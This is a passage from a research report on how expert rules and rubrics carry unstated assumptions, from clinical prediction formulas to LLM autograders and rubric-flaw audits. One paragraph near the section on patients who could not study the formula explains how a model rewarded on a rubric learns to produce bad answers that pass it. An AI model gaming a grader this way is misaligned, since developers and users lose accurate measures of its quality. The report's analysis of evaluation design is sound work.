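The best-known test used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gave each patient 11 scores. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist looked at the scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. The ratings could be checked against diagnoses from seven American hospitals and clinics, which had already classed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, which should have made the task hard to do by simply adding them up.

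For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings and did not use the hospitals' diagnoses, so any accuracy the formula had came from the psychologist's ratings.

The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they came from. Goldberg also fitted formulas to only 86 of the patients and tested them on the other 775, where they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

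The gain is small, and neither the experts nor the formulas did the task well. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in the diagnoses, and 0.28 for about 8%, so a formula can beat an expert and still predict an individual patient's diagnosis poorly.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to these averages did slightly worse (0.33). This suggests that the formulas had outperformed individual psychologists mainly by removing random variation, because averaging had already removed most of it and left a formula little to improve. But averaging takes a lot of work, since every psychologist has to judge every patient.

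### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the "lens model", which treats the truth and the expert's judgement as two things that each depend on the same cues:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula can predict the truth from the cues.
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula can predict the expert's judgements from the same cues.
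- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high if the expert weighs the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to be right when departing from the formula.

A formula applies its own rule with perfect consistency, so replacing the expert with the formula sets Rₛ to 1. The second term disappears and the score becomes G·Rₑ. The replacement gains consistency but loses C, which reflects any valid knowledge the expert has outside the linear rule. The expert scores higher than the formula only if C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²) is greater than G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ).

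Suppose G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.8. The formula scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The expert scores 0.504 + 0.428C, which is 0.55 if C is 0.1 and 0.68 if C is 0.4. They tie when C is about 0.29.

| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented expert with little extra knowledge | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Invented expert with much extra knowledge | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
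| Typical psychologist, all 861 patients | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Typical psychologist, one sample of 181 patients | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The last row comes from one of the seven places that supplied patients, and there the psychologists clearly beat their formulas. Their weights suited these patients badly, but their departures from the formulas were right often enough to make up for it. The overall result does not show that, in this one place, the formulas left out something useful that the psychologists knew.

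A low Rₛ can come from an expert consistently following a rule more complicated than a sum, as well as from tiredness or carelessness. If that rule is right, it raises C, but C was small in most of Goldberg's samples.

### The right cues and the right direction

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested how much the expert's weights contribute. For each of several data sets, they put the cues on a common scale and built 10,000 formulas with random weights. They kept only the choice of cues and the direction in which each cue pointed from human knowledge. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

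| What people tried to predict | People | Formulas of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

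Random weights did about as well as or better than the weights copied from people, and equal weights did better still. The comparison is a little unfair to experts, because the judges in the second and third rows were graduate students. The figure for people in the last row comes from an admissions committee's ratings of only 23 students. But the psychologists in the first row were trained for the task, and the choice of weights made almost no difference there either.

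A simple example shows why weights matter so little. Suppose two cues are unrelated to each other, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth. Adding them with equal weights gives a score with a correlation of 0.57. Doubling the weight of one cue lowers this only to 0.54. Subtracting one cue instead of adding it lowers the correlation to zero.

So a formula can work with bad weights but not with a cue that points the wrong way. Dawes's condition is that a higher value of each cue must point in the same direction whatever the values of the others. The file-counting rule met this condition for human staff but not for software agents.

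Experts are still needed to find and read the cues. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had practically no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. The formula still depended on someone recognising those features under a microscope, a tacit skill that the rule's author could take for granted.

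### How general the result is

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected 78 papers from five decades, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 version covers 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and formulas modelling those judgements would have had a correlation of 0.64. C averaged only 0.05, but that average is partly an assumption. Many experimental papers gave no value for C, so the researchers entered zero, which they thought reasonable given how those experiments worked.

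Related research compares experts with statistical formulas, which need not be based on expert judgement. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most stringent sample, with 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available.

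These comparisons are weaker evidence about tacit assumptions than they seem. In most of them, the researcher gave the expert only the short list of numbers used in the formula. A psychologist who had met the patient might have known much more, but the test excluded that knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. They infer that people in the second group were using information missing from the researchers' models, though even a C of 0.13 is usually too low for the expert to beat the formula.

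C also cannot reveal a condition that was the same for every case in the study, because C is a correlation and something that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Suppose all 861 patients read English well. A patient who does not may get strange scores on the MMPI. A psychologist in the same room would soon see why, but neither the formula nor the estimate of C would reflect the problem. Goldberg's tests on "new" patients could not reveal it either, because those patients came from the same seven places as the original ones.

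### Broken legs

Meehl gave the standard example of when an expert should overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. However, he has just broken his leg. The formula has no cue for broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone who hears about this one knows to reject the prediction.

Experts see broken-leg exceptions to the formula where there are none. If their departures from the formula were mostly justified, C would be high, and it generally isn't. Dawes thinks this is partly because people easily recall the times they knew better than the formula and forget the times they didn't. He suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance so that they can count both.

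Formulas also make errors that look stupid, which people find hard to forgive. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and dropped it because it made obvious mistakes. Those mistakes would have justified dropping it if the clinicians had made fewer, but neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had beaten the formula at this task. The hospital might have done better to let clinicians overrule the formula for a stated reason and then check how those cases turned out.

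The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, argued together in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The psychologist at a suicide prevention centre in Goldberg's example fails the second condition, because the centre only occasionally learns what happened to its callers.

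Dawes knew of only one published study in which experts did better than formulas fitted to their own judgements. In that study, by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the formulas were right about 72%. But the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were fitted to. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right about 80% of the firms, and only nine of the officers did better.

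### Simple rules in new places

A physician challenged Dawes to predict how happy the physician and his wife were. Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple fights from how often they make love, with no fitted weights. In data from 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. In later studies in Oregon and Texas, the formula's scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.81 with couples' own ratings of their happiness. The samples were small and all American, but the formula worked on couples Dawes had never seen, probably because each cue is related to happiness in the same direction in most marriages.

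The Ottawa ankle rules are a more consequential example. Canadian emergency physicians developed them in the early 1990s to decide which injured ankles need an X-ray. A patient with pain near the ankle bones gets one if either of these holds:

- pressing on the back edge or tip of either ankle bone hurts;
- the patient could not take four steps just after the injury and cannot take them in the emergency department.

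A second part of the rules covers the middle of the foot in a similar way.

Hospitals in many countries have adopted the rules, which miss very few fractures but still send many people with unbroken ankles for an X-ray. That balance suits a checklist meant mainly to rule fractures out. It also helps that ankles are much the same in Ottawa as elsewhere. The physicians wrote down much of the context too. Their original study excluded children, pregnant women, people injured more than ten days earlier, and people returning for a second examination. Users also learn not to rely on the rules if a patient is drunk or has lost feeling in the leg, because the patient may not report pain accurately. Those conditions would be easy to leave tacit, because they don't apply to most patients with a sprained ankle.

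### Experts' rubrics in the hands of a language model

The same question arises when a language model applies the experts' rule to grade AI systems' answers. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested this on four kinds of work that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to advanced biology questions, AI agents' attempts to order DNA from a supplier, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. It measured the average gap between the model's score and the experts' score as a share of the grading scale.

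The simplest method gave the model the experts' rubric and the answer in a single prompt. The researchers compared it with more elaborate methods. In one, the model considered separate criteria and a program combined the results. In another, a model first rewrote the rubric in more detail and more precisely. The figures below are for GPT-4.1.

| Average error | Experts' rubric, used whole | Separate criteria | Rubric rewritten by a model | Non-expert people |
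|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| Ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | Not tested |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | Not tested |

A short rubric that experts wrote for people was evidently enough for the model to grade essays much as the experts did. Having a model add detail to the rubric made little difference on the essays, but the same approach made grading considerably worse on other tasks, especially the harmful requests. The researchers suggest that rewriting may simply add noise. The added detail does not replace the conditions that an expert left out.

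The results on separate criteria seem to conflict with the experience of Mu and colleagues, who broke OpenAI's safety policy into narrow statements because language models judged those more accurately. Model size may explain some of the difference. On the biology answers, three smaller models did better with one criterion at a time and two larger ones did better with the whole rubric, although most of these differences could be due to chance.

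RAND compared the model with only three non-experts on the essays and another three on the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, Dev and colleagues estimated that the model led by 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on biology, but the biology lead was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. It could not have beaten the experts in this study because their grades defined the right answer. All 48 biology answers came from one small model, Mistral-7B, so the result does not show how well the rubric would work on a stronger model's more polished mistakes.

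### What human-written criteria add

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write the rubrics they apply, which might remove the need to consult experts. It used 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. For each task, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Seven language models then tried to pick the preferred answer with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human-written criteria.

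| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. The gap was especially wide for safety, where Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer in fewer than a third of pairs using its own criteria, which is worse than guessing, and in about nine out of ten using human criteria. Writing more criteria did not help the models. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per task, but only around 57% with many sets of its own combined.

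Many of the useful human criteria cover something the task leaves unsaid. One user asked, in effect, what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. Under the human criteria, an answer must notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so the judge using them preferred an answer with a made-up rate of 3%. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another. The annotators wrote that a good answer must admit this is unrealistic, whereas the model's criteria called for particular software libraries the user never mentioned.

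Experts often fail to mention conditions like these, so it is encouraging that annotators could write them down without seeing any answers. But the annotators had an advantage over most of the rule-writers in this report, because each list had to work for only one task. An annotator thinking about a particular user's savings can easily see that the interest rate is missing. Nobody then used the same list for a different user in another country, so the experiment doesn't test whether the lists transfer.

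The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges, such as those where the worse answer is much longer or better formatted. Even the best judge with human criteria disagreed with people about 15% of the time. It sometimes noted that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer. Adding more criteria might not fix this.

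### Exact answers in mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest case. If the answer to a problem is 1/2, a program can compare a model's final answer with the stored one without an expert. The correct answer is the same in every hospital, company and country, so in the earlier notation V(x, c) is the same for every c, and a rule can leave out the context without losing anything.

The checker still relies on assumptions about how people write answers. If the expected answer is 1/2, a program that compares text will reject 0.5, "x = 1/2" and 2/4, although all three are correct. A person marking the answers would hardly notice the difference. Developers can make the program convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, but they have to foresee the forms people will use, and an answer such as "all odd numbers greater than 3" can be written in a great many ways. The problem can usually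 be fixed, because anyone who looks at a correct answer that was rejected can see that it is equivalent.

Misses are harder to see. A model may reach the right number through faulty steps, and a checker that compares only final answers will pass it. This was common enough that Zhang and colleagues collected cases where a correct conclusion may hide flawed reasoning. Faulty steps matter to a developer who wants to trust the model's proofs, but not to one who only wants to know how often it gets the right number.

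### Patients who could not study the formula

Each of these rules was applied to something that could not change in response to it. The patients in Goldberg's study had filled in their questionnaires before he wrote any formulas. The answers that RAND's models graded and the pairs in RubricBench also already existed, and an ankle injury does not change according to where a physician is going to press.

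In Texas, the couples who tested Dawes's formula rated their happiness after keeping a record of their lovemaking and fighting. One woman decided to get a divorce when she saw that she was fighting more than loving. Dawes mentions this order of events as a possible reason why the correlation was much higher in Texas than in Oregon. The formula may have looked better than it was because the couples had seen their own figures.

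With AI systems, the effect is more likely to be the opposite. Rewarding a model for scoring well on a rubric trains it to find high-scoring answers, and these will include some that the experts would have rejected. Suppose a rubric wrongly passes one in 50 bad answers when the answers weren't written to score well on it. A model that tries thousands of answers in training, and learns from those that pass, can end up producing the kind of bad answer that passes nearly every time.

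## How hidden assumptions are detected

A builder can search for tacit assumptions before a rule goes into use, and it is easiest to start with the experts who supplied it. The builder can then watch the experts grade, read the rule for flaws, deliberately change the cases or the context, and compare different readers' verdicts.

### Asking experts about real cases

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for drawing out the knowledge people use in skilled work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists methods such as observing experts, having them think aloud, probing their memory of a task, and reviewing critical incidents with them. An expert who has to explain a particular case finds it harder to just repeat the textbook account.

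Experts leave out a lot when nobody asks them for details. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the throat that lets a patient breathe. They compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps based on interviews with three other surgeons.

| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
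|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The three experts also gave separate interviews. On average, they described 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer began to prompt them and 31 in total after prompting, which still left out about a third of the steps.

The study covered only three experts and one procedure, so the exact percentages mean little. The researchers worked from transcripts, so a step that an expert showed without describing may have counted as an omission. Describing an operation also differs from judging someone else's work. But the large share of decisions that the experts left out matters for rule-writers, because a rule mostly records decisions. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* adds that clinical teachers may fill gaps in their memory with faulty assumptions, so an interviewer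 can also record a reason the expert never used.

Interviewing several experts helps reveal what any one of them leaves out. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) used cognitive task analysis to interview three surgeons about each of several basic surgical skills. The interviews produced between 12 and 29 steps per skill, but only 30% to 48% of the steps were mentioned by all three surgeons. Each surgeon omitted 27% to 40% of the steps on average, so someone building an evaluator from a single interview would have missed about a third of what the three supplied together.

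If each expert has a 60% chance of mentioning a condition, and the chances are independent, three experts will all omit it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). This calculation applies only to conditions that some experts think of and others forget. If every expert has worked only with human staff, there may be some conditions that almost none of them would mention, and a fourth interview with a similar expert will hardly change that. Neither surgical study could detect such an omission, because the lists of steps also came from surgeons.

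The choice of question matters as much as the number of experts. An interviewer can ask experts about a critical incident or show them scenarios from ordinary complex work, as *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* did with anaesthesia staff. Incidents seem to be the better source of tacit assumptions, because they often involve the failure of something that normally holds. Everyday scenarios are better for finding routine steps that experts no longer notice.

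An interviewer can also ask about changes that have not happened yet. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* explains how to build checklists for grading surgeons. Its interviews end with a question about how far the necessary skills might change in future. The process typically involves more than 15 experts over three to six months, and few teams that write rubrics for AI will take that long. Larger studies are possible. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes interviews with 102 anaesthesiologists who had worked through simulated emergencies. Simulation also lets the researcher choose which rare condition the expert will meet.

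### Watching experts grade

Some criteria occur to people only when they see an output that violates them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched this happen to nine practitioners who used language models in their companies' products. The practitioners tried a tool called EvalGen, which helps a developer build an evaluator in five steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt under test and suggests criteria, such as a limit on length. The developer can edit these, delete them or add others.
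2. A language model writes several candidate tests for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for an LLM judge.
3. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. The tool looks for the tests that best match these marks, which means few misses and few false alarms.
5. A report card shows the developer how closely the chosen tests agree with the marks.

Practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, an effect called criteria drift. Even practitioners who graded some outputs before writing any criteria refined them as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

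Builders can detect tacit assumptions with little effort by tracking drift, the changes experts make to their criteria. The output that prompted a change usually shows what the old wording took for granted. Saving that output with the new criterion preserves the reason for the change, as the stored cases in ripple-down rules do.

### Discovery or overfitting

A changed criterion may also be a mistake. People can overfit, shaping their criteria to the few outputs they have seen. A developer who has just read three rambling answers may add a strict word limit that later fails an excellent long answer.

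Shankar and colleagues cite evidence for this. In one earlier study, people new to writing prompts threw out potentially good ones after a single failure. In another, even developers and academics who knew language models well seemed to generalise from too few outputs, although they had already set up an automatic evaluation. The nine practitioners also worked on a task the researchers supplied, because their own data might be confidential. Some of their drift may have come from learning an unfamiliar task, and a physician grading answers in her own specialty might drift less.

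A study of nine people who could use the tool however they liked cannot show whether their criteria reflect the task or overfit the outputs they saw. A better test would give two groups of experts different random samples from the same system. If both groups arrive at similar criteria, they have probably discovered something about the task, but if each group's criteria follow its own sample, they have overfitted. A single team can run a similar test by having its expert apply the old and new criteria to fresh outputs, without knowing which criteria are old or new, and checking which verdicts the expert still endorses.

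### How many cases it takes

Grading can reveal an assumption only if a case that breaks it turns up. Suppose a certain context, such as an account that belongs to a software agent, accounts for a share p of all cases. The chance that n random cases include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the builder needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The builder therefore needs about 3/p cases.

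| Share of cases with the context | Random cases needed | Reading time at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

EvalGen asks people who choose to grade first to mark at least five outputs. Five random outputs have a 95% chance of including a particular context only if that context makes up about 45% of cases or more. If it makes up 1% of cases, the chance is about 5%.

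An expert can review a case without noticing what is unusual about it. If a context makes up 1% of cases and the expert notices it half the time, it is noticed in only 0.5% of cases. A 95% chance of noticing it at least once then requires 598 cases instead of 299.

The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the place where people will use the rule. If no accounts at the expert's old workplace belong to software agents, a sample from there won't include any, however large it is. Random sampling from the old workplace is therefore a reasonable way to find common exceptions and a slow way to find rare ones, but it can't find exceptions that exist only in the new context. To find those, somebody has to construct cases or look for flaws in the rule itself.

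### Reading the rule for flaws

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists flaws to look for in rubrics. Three experts each annotated 85 rubrics, drawn from two human-written sources and three produced by language models or other automatic methods. In the first of four rounds, the experts wrote free-form critiques, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories from them. The experts then revised the categories and applied them to further rubrics until no new kind of flaw appeared.

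They ended with eight. The table also gives the F1 score of an LLM classifier tested against the experts' labels on 50 other rubrics. F1 combines the share of the classifier's flags that are correct with the share of flawed rubrics it catches.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Human-written rubrics | Synthetic rubrics | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Words such as "clear" have no objective anchor | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.86 |
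| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.44 |
| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| Hackable | A poor answer can easily get top marks | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.00 |
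| Low signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 |

"Misaligned or rigid" is the flaw closest to a tacit assumption. Its definition covers rubrics that assume a country, an audience or a set of tools that the task never mentions. It was three times as common in human-written rubrics as in synthetic ones, which fits the idea that experts bring their own context. However, the percentages appear to come from small counts, 12 of 19 human-written rubrics and 6 of 30 synthetic ones, so the true ratio could be quite different. Experts also agreed least on this flaw. Pairs gave the same label 80% of the time, compared with an average of 87% across all eight flaws.

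A detector can get a high F1 score for a common flaw simply by flagging every rubric. If the 50 test rubrics had the same mix of flaws as the table, about 73% of them would be subjective, and flagging them all would give an F1 of about 0.85 for that flaw, barely below the classifier's 0.86. For misaligned or rigid rubrics, flagging everything would give only about 0.54, so the classifier's 0.75 is a real improvement. Qi and colleagues also picked each detector's threshold to get the best score on the test rubrics, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. They recommend other signals for the flaws the classifier handles badly. For ungrounded criteria, for example, measuring how much a rubric's scores varied across four answers to the same task worked better (F1 of 0.72).

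In a later version of the work, researchers planted known flaws in expert-written rubrics, then used a simple statistical model to identify each flaw from 17 measurements of the rubric. The model was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for an LLM asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. The researchers planted only one kind of flaw at a time, but real rubrics often have several that overlap.

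Inspecting a rule reveals an assumption only when the wording shows signs of it. For example, a reader can see that a criterion requires Brazil's ambulance number even though the user never mentioned Brazil. The rule "flag any account that opens more than 500 files in an hour" assumes that the account belongs to a person, but nothing in its wording shows this.

### What an inspector's flag is worth

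*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the RIFT categories to the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 classified 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid, and the figure was 55.9% by majority vote of five models.

These figures are less alarming than they would otherwise be, because the models mostly did not agree on which criteria were at fault. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the flaw. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they judged whether an answer met a criterion. Nobody had labelled the flaws by hand, so it is impossible to say which model was right. An earlier comparison found that clinical guidelines support most of the criteria in this benchmark. Both results could be correct, because a criterion can be medically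 sound and still require something the user's question did not call for. However, some of the flags are probably false alarms.

Dixit and Hosseini also measured the effect of one flaw, combining several items in a single criterion. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it gets only 2 if the researchers split the criterion into three worth 2 points each. Splitting a criterion that requires all three signs can raise a score instead, since an answer that mentions two of them goes from 0 points to 4.

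They split the bundled criteria in this way and regraded the same answers. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 15.9 percentage points in the affected conversations. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, the same change lowered scores by 8.4 points, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. If the judge had only become stricter, scores would have fallen in both cases. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

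A change in score doesn't show that the original criterion was wrong. Dixit and Hosseini point out that the physician may have meant "at least one of". The test is useful because it replaces a vague suspicion with a question the physician can answer, which is whether a response with one warning sign is as good as a response with three.

### Damaging the answer

A builder can also look for hidden assumptions by keeping the rule fixed and changing the answers it grades. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that a benchmark had already graded and damaged them by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences, or adding irrelevant ones. A sound evaluator should give lower scores as the damage increases.

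On HealthBench and WildBench, a general benchmark, scores fell steeply when the researchers reversed sentences. Padding had much less effect, and they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. It is unclear from the abstracts how large the fall should have been, and padding is less dangerous than false medical advice. Still, the weak response suggests that experts wrote these criteria, like those that name a drug but no safe dose, for answers from colleagues, who seldom stray off topic.

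A steep fall after heavy damage can also give false comfort, because HealthBench's criteria often missed the single errors that Farrow and colleagues planted.

In the earlier notation, these tests change the case from x to x′ so that the right verdict changes, then check whether R changes too. They find misses within the old context but cannot reveal a dependence on the context, because c stays the same.

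### Reversing the criterion

When a score does not change, the judge may be at fault rather than the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this directly on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by two models, Gemma and LLaMA. A third model rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite. The conversation and the answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have reversed every time. It reversed in 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with LLaMA's.

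The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, so poor rewriting is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Other judges may do much better, as some did when Weng and colleagues gave them a more lenient policy. But a builder should run this check early, because a judge that ignores a reversed criterion will probably also ignore a carefully worded exception, which would waste the work of finding the missing condition.

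### Changing only the context

One way to detect a tacit assumption is to change the context of a case while keeping the case itself the same. The builder asks an expert for a verdict on case x in context c₀, then changes one fact in the context to get c₁ and asks again. If V(x, c₁) differs from V(x, c₀), that fact is a tacit assumption, because the rule receives only x.

For the file-counting rule, the question would be: "This account opened 4,000 files in an hour. Does your verdict change if the account belongs to a program?" A single question like this can expose an assumption that thousands of cases from the old workplace would not reveal. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench was a large experiment of this kind because it kept the medical problems but changed the country.

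For each changed fact, the expert should see at least one case that the rule flags and one that it passes, because a flagged case can reveal only a false alarm in the new context and a passed case can reveal only a miss. Testing 15 facts on four cases takes 60 questions besides the four original verdicts, perhaps an afternoon's work. Testing every pair of facts as well, to find assumptions that matter only together, would add 420 questions (105 pairs on four cases each), so a builder has to choose which pairs to test.

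If the expert gives the same verdicts for a different country, the builder has some reason to use the rule there unchanged.

The method has two weaknesses. First, somebody must think of the fact to change. The five kinds of assumption (the setting, the mix of cases, the one being judged, the reader and the use of the verdict) can suggest facts but may miss some. Second, the expert has to judge a situation outside their experience, and the builders of ripple-down rules found that answers become speculative in such situations. For example, an analyst who has never worked with software agents may not know that a code search opens thousands of files. It helps to ask someone who knows the new context, or to run the rule there for a while and show the expert what it flagged.

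When an LLM judge applies the rule, the builder must also decide whether to show the judge the changed fact. If the record mentions that the account belongs to a program, the judge may consider this even though the rule doesn't mention it. That could correct the verdict, but it would hide the gap from anyone who reads only the rule.

### Comparing readers

Some assumptions concern what words mean. A rule has interpretive ambiguity if competent readers can reasonably interpret its wording differently. For example, "Do not share customer data with third parties" may or may not forbid an agent from sending a file to a contractor who works in the company's own office. The rule's author probably had one reading in mind and never noticed the other. Legal systems cope with this because courts settle disputed readings and later cases follow them, whereas an LLM judge normally interprets the rule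 afresh each time.

A builder can find wording that hides an assumption by giving the same cases to several readers, either people or models, and looking at where they disagree. If a share q of the readers flags a case, two readers picked at random, with replacement, disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is highest, at 0.5, when the readers split evenly, so the builder can sort the cases by it and take the top ones to the expert.

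A specification stress test applies the same idea to the documents that set out how a model should behave. The tester writes requests that bring two of a document's principles into conflict and compares how different models respond. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 study by Zhang and others (a different group from the makers of RubricBench) with exposing contradictions and ambiguities in carefully written specifications by measuring how much models' behaviour diverged.

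Judges can disagree for reasons other than a hidden assumption, such as a policy that one model learned in training or ordinary variation between identical runs. The builder should first repeat each judge's runs and set aside the cases where its own verdict changes. A person then needs to read the remaining disagreements. The rule needs rewriting if its wording supports both verdicts, but if one verdict disregards the wording, the judge that gave it needs replacing.

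OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks used another kind of disagreement, between the tests and the models' attempted solutions.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared assumption

High agreement between experts shows that they apply the same standard, but that standard may rest on an assumption they all share. Agreement therefore does not prove that a rule is sound, though teams often treat it as proof.

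As long as every account belongs to a person, analysts who would clear a software agent give the same verdicts as analysts who would not. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of whether their judgement depends on the account holder being a person.

Adding experts does not help. Say that analysts rate how suspicious an agent's session is on a ten-point scale. Each rating differs from the right one by a shared error b, which comes from their common experience with people, and a personal error with variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

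b² + σ²/n.

With b = 2 and σ = 2, one analyst has an expected squared error of 8, and the average of 16 analysts has one of 4.25. Even a thousand analysts would not bring it below 4, because averaging reduces the random error in their ratings but not the bias b they share.

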